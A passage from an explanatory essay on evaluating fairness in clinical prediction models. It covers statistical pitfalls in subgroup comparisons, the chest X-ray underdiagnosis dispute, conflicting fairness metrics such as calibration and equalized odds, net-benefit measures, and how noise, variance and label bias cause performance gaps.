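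These calculations assume that every observation is independent, which is false when one patient contributes several X-rays. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, measured the effect in 416 chest X-ray models. When they accounted for repeated images, the gap in false positive rates expected from chance alone was typically about twice as large as when they counted each image separately. A study that ignores repeated images will therefore report too many gaps.

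### Many comparisons

A researcher who compares enough groups will find a gap somewhere, even if the model works equally well for everyone. With 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Combining characteristics quickly increases the number of groups. Two sexes, four age bands and four racial groups give 32 combinations, each with a small share of the patients.

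Comparing only the best and worst groups creates a similar problem, because some group always scores lowest. In one hospital that Lotfinia and colleagues studied, the AUROC of the best and worst racial groups typically differed by 0.060, but chance alone would have produced a difference of about 0.046. In Roller and colleagues' study, the mortality model scored highest for Hispanic patients (0.77, compared with 0.62 for white patients), but Hispanic patients made up only 3% of the data and the difference was not significant. Of the four comparisons the researchers tested, only the one between white and Black patients showed a significant difference.

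The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, a gap counts as significant only if chance would produce one that large less than 0.25% of the time. The gap between A and B would not count as significant, since chance would produce one that large about 3% of the time. A milder correction limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps a researcher reports. The software *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) makes such corrections for medical imaging models and searches for intersections worth examining.

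Every correction for multiple comparisons makes real gaps harder to detect, which is a serious problem when a missed gap means missed disease. A reasonable compromise is to name a few comparisons in advance, on grounds like those the Stanford interviewees gave, and to treat any other gap as a hypothesis to test in new patients.

### Showing that a gap is small

To show that a model works about equally well for two groups, researchers need an equivalence test. They assume that the gap is at least as large as a stated margin and must find evidence that it is smaller, whereas in an ordinary test they assume there is no gap and look for evidence of one. They usually calculate a 90% confidence interval for the gap and check that all of it lies within the margin on both sides of zero.

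Suppose the equivalence margin is 5 percentage points and the model catches 17 of 20 ill patients in group A and 34 of 40 in group B. Both sensitivities are 85%, but the 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from −16 to 16 points, so the study has not shown equivalence. With 100 ill patients in A and 200 in B, and the same sensitivities, the interval would still extend 7 points each way. Showing equivalence would take about 210 ill patients in A and 420 in B, even with no observed gap.

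A developer can report no significant gap by testing few patients, whereas a small study makes an equivalence test harder to pass. The equivalence test is therefore better when a regulator or hospital wants assurance before a model is used, though it could also keep a useful model from groups too small to study.

Someone has to choose the margin, because it cannot be derived from statistics. For the original A and B results, the 90% interval for the gap is about 3 to 17 points. That is good evidence of a gap, but not enough to tell whether it is larger or smaller than 5 points. The FDA has proposed numerical margins for pulse oximeters, the fingertip sensors that estimate blood oxygen, but most developers of clinical models have no such number to aim for.

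### How the choice of test patients creates or hides a gap

A larger sample reduces the role of chance, but it doesn't help if the test patients differ from the people the hospital will use the model on. Suppose the model catches 95% of advanced cases and 65% of early ones in both group A and group B. If five-sixths of A's ill test patients have advanced disease but only half of B's do, the model's sensitivity will be 90% in A and 80% in B, entirely because of the mix of cases.

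The effect on patients depends on why the groups differ in disease stage. If the researchers took A's patients from hospital wards and B's from a screening programme, the gap may disappear in ordinary use. If doctors generally test B's patients at an earlier stage of disease, the model will miss more of them in practice too.

In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) analyse performance gaps between groups using causal diagrams, which show what influences what, including who ends up in the data. They consider an ideal model that gives every patient the exact probability of disease supported by the available information. Even with unlimited and representative data, this model will usually perform unequally if the groups differ in their risks, so equal performance is an unreliable sign of fairness.

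Unrepresentative data can also hide a gap. In one simulation, 80% of people without the condition enter the dataset. Among people who have it, 50% enter from one group but only 25% from the other, as might happen if ill members of the second group had less access to care. For patients whose true risk is 50%, an ideal model trained on this dataset would predict a risk of about 38% in the first group and 24% in the second. Its predictions would still match the recorded outcomes in both groups when tested on more data from the same source, so the test would not reveal the gap unless it included the people missing from the data.

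Pfohl and colleagues recommend supplementing the usual comparison with a weighted one. To compare B with the whole population, a researcher gives more weight to patients who resemble those in B, for instance in how advanced their disease is, and then checks whether a gap remains. In the example above, the gap would disappear. Pfohl and colleagues warn that a bad model can also pass this check, and that when selection has distorted the data, no calculation is reliable without assumptions about how the distortion arose.

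Lotfinia and colleagues had X-rays with recorded race from two hospitals. When they pooled the data, AUROC differed significantly by race in 40 of 117 models. But all the Hispanic patients came from one hospital and most of the Asian patients from the other, so comparing races partly meant comparing hospitals. Within each hospital, none of the 117 differences was significant.

### The dispute over chest X-rays

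These problems arose together in a 2021 argument over whether chest X-ray models miss disease in patients whom medicine already serves badly. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks on three public datasets totalling 707,626 images: MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital, CheXpert from Stanford, and ChestX-ray14 from the research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health. The networks learned to predict several diseases and a "no finding" label for X-rays without any of them. The researchers defined the underdiagnosis rate as the share of patients with a finding whom the model wrongly labelled "no finding", and used one threshold for all patients.

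In MIMIC-CXR, the only dataset for which the study had race and insurance data, underdiagnosis was more common in women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Rates were often higher still in patients who belonged to more than one of these groups, and highest in patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid. CheXpert showed similar patterns by sex and age. In ChestX-ray14, by contrast, the highest rates were in men and in patients over 80, although the estimate for the over-80s was based on very few images and the hospital admits only patients with illnesses that it is studying.

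The groups with more false all-clears also had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this as evidence against random error, which would have raised both rates. They concluded that the models were selectively underdiagnosing under-served patients, and perhaps amplifying a bias that doctors already had.

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, replied that the groups differed in age and disease prevalence, so a single threshold would be expected to produce unequal error rates. In CheXpert, 9% of Black women over 40 and 21% of those under 40 had a "no finding" label. For white women, the figures were 7% and 15%.

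A calculation with the figures for Black women shows how this could work. If an ambiguous X-ray is of a kind three times as common among patients without a finding as among those with one, the probability of no finding is about 23% for a woman over 40 and about 44% for a younger woman. A network that can infer age from the image and clears patients when this probability is above 30% will clear the younger woman and flag the older one. Across many patients, the younger group will get more false all-clears and fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found this pattern, and it would arise even if every probability were correct.

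The critics' other main objection concerned the labels, which a program had extracted from radiologists' written reports. In a check against radiologists' own annotations, CheXpert's "no finding" label scored 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement. If doctors had also overlooked disease in some groups, a model that repeated their mistakes could show no gap, as the schizophrenia model did, while one that correctly spotted the overlooked disease would appear to be making errors. Bernhardt and colleagues argued that the experiment could not separate bias in the model from bias in the data, not that the models were fair. Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) made a related criticism in the same journal, in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*.

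In their original paper, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already warned that the labels might be biased, and argued that more frequent underdiagnosis disadvantages a group even when lower prevalence is the reason. According to Lee (2022) in *Diagnosis*, a news report on the exchange, they accepted several of the points about prevalence, biased training data and automatic labelling in their reply. They maintained that the datasets contain biases that developers must address before clinics use such models.

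Later studies have reproduced the unequal error rates. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested a newer kind of model on MIMIC-CXR and found that the rate of false all-clears differed by about 20 percentage points between women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80. Sutariya and Petersen re-examined the "no finding" label in the same dataset, using one X-ray per patient, and found that specificity differed significantly between racial groups but AUROC did not.

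Lotfinia and colleagues' study is the broadest test so far. It measures false alarms and missed cases for 13 specific findings, such as a collapsed lung, rather than false all-clears. At the Boston hospital, false positive rates differed significantly by race in 107 of 117 models, typically by 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding. At Stanford, they differed significantly in 54 models, typically by 6 per 100. Groups with fewer false alarms also tended to have lower sensitivity, as one would expect if a shared threshold is effectively stricter for some groups.

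This supports Bernhardt and colleagues' point about the threshold, at least for race. It also means the unequal error rates were not due to chance. But the study does not show that the models rank patients of every race equally well, because in the Boston data a racial difference in AUROC typically had to exceed about 0.08 to be detected. How well the models ranked patients did differ by age, significantly so in 64 of the 117 models, and changing the threshold cannot fix that.

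The objection about labels remains open because Lotfinia and colleagues used the labels that came with the datasets. Bernhardt and colleagues' remedy was to relabel the images without the original mistakes.

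## Which measure of performance should be equal

Within each hospital, the chest X-ray models showed no detectable racial difference in how well they ranked patients, but their false positive rates differed by race. The models are therefore unfair by the standard of equal false positive rates, but not by the standard of equal ranking accuracy. People who disagree about which standard to use can accept the same figures, so more data can't settle the disagreement.

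### The main candidates

A fairness metric is a quantity that a given definition of fairness requires to be equal across groups. Researchers have proposed more than two dozen definitions, according to Gao and colleagues. Five come up most often.

| Fairness metric | What must be equal across groups |
|---|---|
| Equal sensitivity ("equal opportunity") | The share of ill patients whom the model flags |
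| Equalized odds | Sensitivity and the false positive rate |
| Equal positive predictive value ("predictive parity") | The share of flagged patients who are ill |
| Calibration within groups | The share of patients who are ill at each predicted risk, which must also match that risk |
| Statistical parity | The share of all patients whom the model flags |

Statistical parity, which requires a model to flag equal shares of each group, rarely suits medicine. Multiple sclerosis is more common in women than in men, so a model that made no mistakes would flag a larger share of women and fail this requirement. A model that met it would have to miss some women with the disease or flag some men without it.

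The other four all have some appeal. A patient with cancer wants the same chance of detection as anyone else with cancer, which equal sensitivity provides. A doctor wants a flag or a predicted risk to mean the same thing whoever the patient is, which requires equal positive predictive value for flags and equal calibration for predicted risks.

### Why they conflict

Suppose the hospital improves its model so that sensitivity and specificity are 90% in both group A and group B. The model now satisfies equalized odds, but its positive predictive value still differs between the groups.

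| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients flagged | 90 of 100 | 180 of 200 |
| Well patients flagged | 90 of 900 | 80 of 800 |
| Positive predictive value | 90 / 180 = 50% | 180 / 260 = 69% |

Group A has fewer ill patients who can be true positives and more well patients who can be false positives. For 69% of flags in A to be correct at the same sensitivity, the model could wrongly flag only 40 of A's 900 well patients, a false positive rate of 4.4% against 10% in B. Raising sensitivity in A instead would not be enough, because even if the model caught all 100 ill patients, the 90 false positives would limit positive predictive value to 53%.

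Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general relationship, in which *p* is prevalence and PPV is positive predictive value:

False positive rate = *p*/(1−*p*) × (1−PPV)/PPV × sensitivity

If a model detects some cases and has the same sensitivity and positive predictive value (PPV) in two groups with different prevalence, its false positive rates in those groups must differ. The only exception is a model that raises no false alarms in either group, which makes its PPV 100% in both.

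The result helped explain a dispute about COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, which makes COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova showed that both could be right. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a rating with equal predictive value was bound to produce unequal error rates.

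*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for risk scores. In medical terms, its three conditions are calibration within groups, the same average score for ill patients in both groups, and the same average score for well patients in both groups. These conflict because, in a calibrated model, the predicted risks in a group add up to the number of people who are ill. Suppose the average score is *x* for ill patients and *y* for well patients. In group A, with 100 ill and 900 well patients, 100*x* + 900*y* = 100, so *y* = (1−*x*)/9. In group B, with 200 ill and 800 well patients, 200*x* + 800*y* = 200, so *y* = (1−*x*)/4. Both equations hold only if *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, which means the model gives every ill patient a risk of 100% and every well patient a risk of zero.

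So a model can meet all three conditions only if its predictions are perfect or prevalence is equal in both groups. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a model can come close to meeting them only if its predictions are nearly perfect or prevalence is nearly equal. The conflict can be mild when prevalence is similar. If prevalence in B were 11% instead of 20%, the improved model's PPV would be 53% in B and 50% in A, a gap few hospitals would worry about.

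*Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* (2022) points out that a model can be calibrated within groups and still have equal error rates, which people sometimes assume the theorems rule out. The improved model could do this by giving flagged patients a risk of 50% in A and 69% in B, and unflagged patients 1.2% and 2.7%. Those scores are calibrated, and with a threshold of 10%, sensitivity and specificity are 90% in both groups. Ill patients would still have different average scores, 45% in A and 63% in B. The model would also need data on each patient's group, or data from which the group can be inferred.

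Developers are unlikely to arrive at that combination by accident. *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning* (Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt) shows that in many settings ordinary training leads to calibration within groups without anyone aiming for it. It also proves that as a model gets closer to the best achievable fit, it violates equalized odds more strongly.

### Are unequal error rates unfair?

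The legal scholar Deborah Hellman defends comparing error rates. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), she imagines a disease test given to 100 Greens, of whom 66 are sick, and 100 Blues, of whom 38 are. About 75% of positive results are correct in each group. But the test catches 91% of sick Greens and only 42% of sick Blues, and it clears 41% of healthy Greens and 92% of healthy Blues.

Hellman argues that predictive value concerns what a doctor should believe, whereas fairness usually concerns how people are treated, which also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. In one of her examples, a bat had got into a house where there was a baby. The paediatrician thought it unlikely that the bat had bitten the baby or had rabies, but recommended rabies shots anyway because the untreated disease is fatal. In another example, an exam measures men's knowledge less accurately than women's.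 Whether this is unfair to men depends on whether the errors raise or lower their grades.

Hellman therefore looks at the balance between the two kinds of error. The false positive rate is about six times the false negative rate for Greens but a seventh of it for Blues, so the test leans towards false alarms for Greens and false reassurance for Blues. She thinks such an imbalance gives reason to suspect that the data are biased or that the algorithm compounds an earlier injustice, but that the imbalance is not unfair in itself.

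In medicine, belief and action are harder to separate than this suggests. The paediatrician needed at least a rough probability to weigh against the drawbacks of the shots, and would not have recommended them at odds of one in a billion. If a model understates risk in one group, even conscientious doctors will undertreat that group. Hellman accepts that accurate beliefs often matter for action, and that unequal predictive accuracy can be unfair, depending on how the errors are distributed.

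Hedden (2021), *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues for giving priority to calibration instead. In its example, each person receives a random coin labelled with its chance of landing heads, then goes at random to one of two rooms. An algorithm reports the number on the label as the person's risk score and predicts heads if it is above 50%. The algorithm does not use the room, and no other algorithm could be expected to predict as well. The table assumes that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate.

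| | First room | Second room |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 with a 75% chance of heads, 8 with 12.5% | 10 with a 60% chance of heads, 10 with 40% |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |

The algorithm violates all of the 11 statistical criteria that Hedden considers except calibration within groups, even though prevalence is equal in the two rooms. Since the algorithm treats nobody unfairly because of their room, Hedden concludes that none of the ten violated criteria is necessary for fairness.

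The error rates differ because the first room has more clear-cut cases and the second has more coins near 50%. Patients can differ in the same way. Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients each include 100 who are ill, and doctors test anyone with a risk of at least 10%. In the first group, 200 patients have a 45% risk and 800 have a 1.25% risk. In the second, 500 have a 15% risk and 500 have a 5% risk. Sensitivity is 90% in the first group and 75% in the second, and the false positive rates are 12% and 47%, even though every predicted risk is correct and doctors apply the same rule to every patient. To raise sensitivity to 90% in the second group, doctors would have to test 300 more people whose risk they consider too low to justify testing.

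This objection, known as infra-marginality, is a strong argument against treating unequal error rates as unfair in themselves. But the spread of predicted risks also depends on the quality of a hospital's records. Gao and colleagues report that family history, an important predictor of cancer, is less reliably documented for Black patients. With worse information, a model separates ill from well patients less clearly, so it can be calibrated for Black patients and still miss more of their cancers. The hospital's poor records then harm Black patients, even though the same rule applies to everyone.

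Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarises a reply to Hedden by Viganò, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, who argue that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints. One difference is that a coin's label states that coin's own chance of landing heads, whereas a clinical model infers a patient's risk from other people's records. Hedden acknowledges that his coin example is unrealistic and that race, unlike the rooms in the example, influences people's features and has been a basis of oppression. He answers that one fair algorithm that violates a criterion is enough to show that the criterion is not necessary for fairness. This is sound for fairness in general, but it does not show that equal error rates are never required of predictions about patients.

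Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, challenges calibration, the one criterion that Hedden does not reject. He argues that people do not consider a lack of calibration to be unfair bias in ordinary settings such as hiring, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different.

Calibration has other weaknesses as a test of fairness. If the true rates of a disease are 10% in A and 20% in B, a model that gave every patient their group's rate as their risk would be calibrated within both groups, but a threshold of 15% would flag everyone in B and nobody in A. Hedden agrees that calibration is probably not sufficient for fairness. A model can also be calibrated for women overall and for Black patients overall but not for Black women, so the same score may still correspond to a different actual risk for them.

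Hedden accepts that unequal error rates may be some evidence of unfairness, so he and Hellman disagree less about these rates than their conclusions suggest.

### Judging a model by its decisions

A third approach is to judge a model by how its decisions affect patients. Kasy (2024) argues in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality* that research should focus on how automated decisions affect the distribution of welfare. In medicine, the usual measure is net benefit, calculated as TP/N − (FP/N) × *t*/(1−*t*).

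The original model has a sensitivity of 90% in A and 80% in B. If a flag leads to a further test and the threshold is 10%, as with ADNEX, each false positive cancels one-ninth of the benefit of a true positive.

- Group A: 90/1,000 − 90/1,000 × 1/9 = 0.080
- Group B: 160/1,000 − 80/1,000 × 1/9 = 0.151

Net benefit is nearly twice as high in B, mainly because B has twice as many cases. A perfect model would have a net benefit of 0.1 in A and 0.2 in B. Dividing the model's net benefit by these maximums gives its standardized net benefit, which is 80% in A and 76% in B.

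The comparison changes again if the hospital considers what it would do without the model. Testing everyone would have a net benefit of zero in A, the same as testing nobody, but 0.111 in B. The model therefore adds 0.080 in A and half as much, 0.040, in B, so it is worth using in both groups.

Naderalvojoud, Curtin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility*, propose comparing standardized net benefit across a range of thresholds instead of at one. Using data from 397,150 US Veterans Health Administration patients, they tested a Stanford model that predicts prolonged opioid use after surgery. Among patients who had taken opioids before, the model became useful only at a threshold of about 50%, compared with about 20% in the general cohort. They treat this as a fairness problem, but it may largely reflect prevalence. Treating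 everyone is worthwhile until the threshold reaches the prevalence, so in a group where about half of patients have the outcome, a model can add little at lower thresholds. The model also ranked these patients less well, with an AUROC of 0.63 compared with 0.68 for those who had not taken opioids before, which is a clearer sign of a problem.

A further problem is that treating nobody has a net benefit of zero in every group, even though it does more harm where the disease is more common. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, correct for this by including how much disease each group has to begin with:

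Subgroup net benefit = 1 − prevalence + λ × net benefit

Here λ is the share of the disease's harm that treatment prevents. A group scores 1 if nobody in it has the disease, or if treatment fully cures everyone who does, with no false positives. Without the model, group A scores 0.90 and group B scores 0.80. If treatment prevents half the harm, the model raises these scores to 0.94 and 0.88, so it narrows the health gap even though it is less sensitive in group B.

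Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues applied the measure to models that predict type 2 diabetes, using data on 477,558 people in the UK. With no intervention, white people scored 9,801 per 10,000 and Asian people 9,380. A model that used ethnicity as an input narrowed this gap by 48 points while helping both groups. A model without ethnicity helped Asian people less, because it underestimated their risk. Referring a random 5% of people for preventive care narrowed the gap by 25 points but made both groups worse off, so a smaller gap is not always an improvement.

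Net benefit usually considers only whether to flag a patient, with one trade-off. In *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) follow the decisions further for UTICalc, which estimates the risk of a urinary tract infection in feverish children aged 2 to 23 months. Doctors use it to decide whether to collect urine with a catheter, which is uncomfortable for the child. The 2018 version used race as an input, which the 2022 version replaced with the child's history of infections and how long the fever had lasted.

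Removing race reduced the average gap in sensitivity between Black children and others from 44 percentage points to 14. Among the 112 Black children in the test, the version without race recommended a catheter for 27 for whom the old version had not, and no longer recommended one for seven. Among the other 180 children, it added eight recommendations and dropped 35.

Anderson and colleagues then built a decision tree covering the catheter, the urine test, antibiotics and resistant infections. They gave each outcome a utility and averaged the utilities, weighted by probability. The average was 0.950 on a scale from 0 to 1 with both versions. The gap in average utility between the racial groups shrank from 0.015 to 0.007, but the change was not significant. Anderson and colleagues concluded that the revision made the predictions fairer but not the outcomes.

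The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The gap in utility more than halved, and a test on 292 children could easily miss a real improvement. The utilities come from medical bills, so a missed infection counts as a second $900 emergency visit and $4 of antibiotics, with nothing for pain or kidney damage. The tree also uses UTICalc's predicted risks instead of what happened to the children. By the paper's formula, Black children had the higher expected utility with both versions. But a version that predicts lower risks for Black children will tend to show better outcomes for them, whether or not their actual outcomes are better. Recalibrating the risks, as Anderson and colleagues also did, reduces this problem. The study is better evidence that sensitivity and outcomes can diverge than that they diverged in this case.

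### Ranking patients across groups

An AUROC calculated for women measures only how well a model ranks them against other women, but a hospital that offers treatment to the patients with the highest scores is also comparing women with men.

Earlier metrics calculated a separate figure for every pairing of groups, which produces 25 figures for five groups. *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes one figure per group. This group-level AUROC takes every pair of one ill and one well patient in which at least one belongs to the group, and measures how often the model scores the ill patient higher. A companion version uses the time until patients fall ill.

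They tested both versions on PREVENT, a set of equations for predicting heart disease and stroke, using the records of 166,088 US patients.

| | AUROC within the group | Group-level AUROC | Group-level version using time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic patients | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Non-Hispanic patients | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Patients with public insurance | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.63 |

The usual comparison shows no difference between Hispanic and non-Hispanic patients. The group-level AUROC suggests PREVENT serves Hispanic patients worse, but the version using time suggests it serves them better. The two versions also give conflicting results for public insurance. Until someone explains these reversals, a hospital cannot rely on either version to identify the patients a model serves badly.

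Like error rates, the new figures depend on how much risk differs between groups. Patients who fall ill in a low-risk group may have lower scores than many healthy patients in other groups, and those scores can be correct. Wang and colleagues themselves warn against using the metric alone, since it does not measure calibration.

### One model, several verdicts

The hospital's original model looks different under each standard. For the two ranking measures, the table treats the flag as the model's score.

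| Standard | Group A | Group B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sensitivity | 90% | 80% | Unfair to B |
| Equal false positive rates | 10% | 10% | Fair |
| Equal positive predictive value | 50% | 67% | Unfair to A |
| Hellman's ratio of false positive to false negative rate | 1.0 | 0.5 | Reason to suspect unfairness to B |
| Calibration within groups | 50% of flagged and 1% of unflagged patients are ill | 67% and 5% | Fair if the predicted risks match these rates |
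| AUROC within groups | 0.90 | 0.85 | Worse for B |
| Group-level AUROC | 0.87 | 0.86 | Nearly equal |
| Net benefit added by the model | 0.080 | 0.040 | Worth using in both, though B gains less |

Where missed cases do the most harm, sensitivity is the natural measure to compare first, but a gap in sensitivity does not show how the hospital should respond. The hospital could close the gap by finding 20 more cases in B. If nine unnecessary tests are acceptable for each additional case found, this is worth doing as long as it causes no more than 180 extra false alarms. The hospital could also close the gap by missing ten more cases in A, which would make sensitivity equal but reduce net benefit.

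Every figure in the table depends on the recorded diagnoses being correct. If doctors had overlooked another 50 cases in group B and the model had flagged none of them, its true sensitivity in that group would be 160 out of 250, or 64%. Hellman raises the same problem about COMPAS, whose developers could count only arrests, not crimes.

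## Whether the cause of a gap can excuse it

Suppose a model catches 90% of cases in group A and 80% in group B. Its developer might say that the disease is harder to detect in B. If that is true, the developer seems less to blame than one who trained a model almost entirely on patients from A. But the missed patients are equally ill in both cases, so a good explanation may excuse the developer without making the model acceptable.

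### Bias, variance and noise

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) splits a model's error in each group into three parts that call for different remedies.

Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with the available inputs. If two patients have identical records but only one is ill, no model can tell them apart. Variance is error that depends on which patients happened to be in the training data, and it tends to be high when a flexible model has few patients to learn from. Bias, used here only in its technical sense, is the error other than noise that remains after averaging over many possible training sets. It arises when a model is too simple for the real pattern, such as a straight line fitted to a curved relationship.

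The gap between two groups is then the sum of three differences:

Gap = (noise in B − noise in A) + (bias in B − bias in A) + (variance in B − variance in A)

The hospital's model misses 10% of ill patients in A and 20% in B. The following breakdown of those shares is invented.

| Part | Group A | Group B | Difference | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 6% | 9% | 3 points | Measure something new about the patients |
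| Bias | 2% | 2% | 0 points | Use a more flexible model |
| Variance | 2% | 9% | 7 points | Train on more patients, especially from B |
| Total | 10% | 20% | 10 points | |

With enough extra patients to eliminate the variance, the model would miss 8% of cases in A and 11% in B. The hospital could reduce missed cases in B further by lowering the threshold there, but that would cause more false alarms.

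Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs between groups, a model can have equal error rates only if it gets new information or performs worse than the best possible model. Many methods for making models fairer reduce performance, some by changing predictions at random. Chen and colleagues consider randomisation unjustifiable in clinical tasks such as scoring how ill a patient is.

Noise depends on the model's inputs. It reflects everything relevant that nobody measured, so adding a new blood test could reduce it. Developers can estimate variance by retraining the model on random samples of their data, but no method reliably estimates noise without assumptions about the data, so they can rarely prove that a gap is due to noise.

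A developer can partly check whether more data would narrow a gap by using a learning curve, which plots error against the number of training patients. If the gap is still shrinking as the data grow, the developer has not yet reached the limit of what more data can do. When Chen and colleagues predicted people's incomes from census data, the difference between men and women in false negative rates fell by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. They estimated that a difference of about 4 percentage points would remain with unlimited data of the same kind.

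Chen and colleagues also predicted deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients in Boston. More training data reduced errors in every ethnic group but narrowed only some of the gaps between groups. Among patients with cancer, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, which suggests where to look for additional data or measurements. They conclude that making a model fairer often requires spending money on better data rather than accepting lower accuracy.

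### Too few patients from a group

White patients made up 71% of the intensive-care data, yet the model was most accurate for Hispanic patients, who made up 3%. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (Petersen, Holm and colleagues, 2023) uses the same decomposition to explain why having few patients from a group only sometimes makes a model less accurate for that group.

A shortage of patients from a minority group can increase bias and variance but not noise. If the same signs indicate disease in everyone, a model can learn them from the majority and work just as well for the minority. If the signs differ, a simple model will mostly fit the majority, because the majority has the most weight in training. A flexible model could learn both patterns, but it may not if it has few examples from the minority.

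The evidence is mixed on whether models work worse for groups with less data. *(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection* (2024) tested models that flag unusual medical images. The larger a group's share of the training data, the better the models worked for that group, with correlations of 0.98 for sex, 0.97 for age and 0.68 for race. But *Early and fair COVID-19 outcome risk assessment using robust feature selection* (2023) reports that its models performed best for Asian patients and patients with no recorded race, even though both groups were small.

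Petersen and colleagues discuss an experiment in which Larrazabal and colleagues trained chest X-ray models on different mixes of men and women. The models generally did better on each sex when more of the training images came from that sex. But for some diseases, including collapsed lung, they worked less well in women even when trained only on women. In Petersen and colleagues' own study of Alzheimer's disease, replacing some of the men's brain scans with women's slightly improved performance in both sexes. Training on more data from one group can help both when the signs of a disease are similar in the two groups but clearer in that one.

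When a gap arises because the data include too few patients from a group, the remedy is to add new patients from that group. Developers often reuse the patients they have by giving them more weight or generating artificial copies, which adds no information. *Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction* (2024) found that oversampling women in this way did not remove the gap in heart disease models and could make overall performance worse. Carruthers, Straw and colleagues (2022), in *Representational ethical model calibration*, found something similar with a model that predicts blood sugar control in UK volunteers. The model's overall error was initially 0.169. Oversampling the groups with the largest errors reduced their average error by 0.027 but increased it by 0.081 in the other groups.

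A developer is usually to blame for having too few patients from a group if it could have recruited more. A company that sells a model nationwide has little excuse for training it at one hospital. A developer has a better excuse if the disease is very rare or earlier researchers left few records to work with. Petersen and colleagues note that medical research has long concentrated on men and on Western populations, so the fault may lie with people who had no part in building the model. Even then, the developer can count its patients from each group and warn hospitals about the groups with few.

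### Poor measurements, missing data and harder cases

Adding data from more patients will not close a gap caused by worse measurements in one group. Breast tissue obscures part of the chest in frontal X-rays, which may be why Larrazabal and colleagues' models missed some diseases in women. Abdominal ultrasound images are less clear in obese patients, and pulse oximeters depend on light that darker skin absorbs differently. Measurement quality can also vary for social reasons, such as when members of one group tend to go to hospitals with older scanners.

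A condition can also be harder to predict because an important cause is missing from the inputs. Petersen and colleagues give the example of hormone levels, which fluctuate more in women and matter in many diagnoses. A model without hormone measurements tends to do worse for women on those diagnoses. Older patients more often have several illnesses at once, which can also make their outcomes harder to predict.

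Missing data can also cause performance gaps. Gao and colleagues reported that hospitals document family history of cancer less reliably for Black patients. Staff could fix this by asking patients and recording their answers. A statistician would still count the resulting errors as noise, because no model could do better with the existing records. The hospital may therefore be to blame for such a gap even if the developer is not.

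A disease can therefore be "harder to predict" in some patients because of their bodies or because of the care they received. The remedies are often similar: a better measurement, a further test for patients whose results are unclear, or a narrower task that the model can perform well for everyone. Better reference standards can also help. Petersen and colleagues report that Daneshjou and colleagues greatly reduced the performance gaps between skin colours in models that diagnose skin disease by training them further on images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses.

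### Labels that mean different things

All these explanations assume that the recorded outcomes are correct. If labels are wrong at random, a test can show a gap that does not exist. Suppose a model makes no mistakes, but 10% of older patients' labels are wrong and 2% of younger patients' are. The model will appear to be 90% accurate in older patients and 98% in younger ones, although only the test needs correcting. A similar problem may affect the standard chest X-ray datasets, because Zhang and colleagues found that their labels were least reliable for the oldest patients.

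Systematic errors are more dangerous because a test that uses the same labels will hide them, as with the schizophrenia model. The best-known example is the US care-management algorithm that predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the algorithm's inputs, its predictions and the patients' later outcomes, which outside researchers can rarely do with a commercial product.

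Health systems used the algorithm to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex illnesses, such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3% for its programme and asked primary care doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

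The algorithm used one year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict how much a patient's care would cost the next year, and it did this about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. A developer who checked the scores against costs, as is usual in the industry, would have found almost no racial difference.

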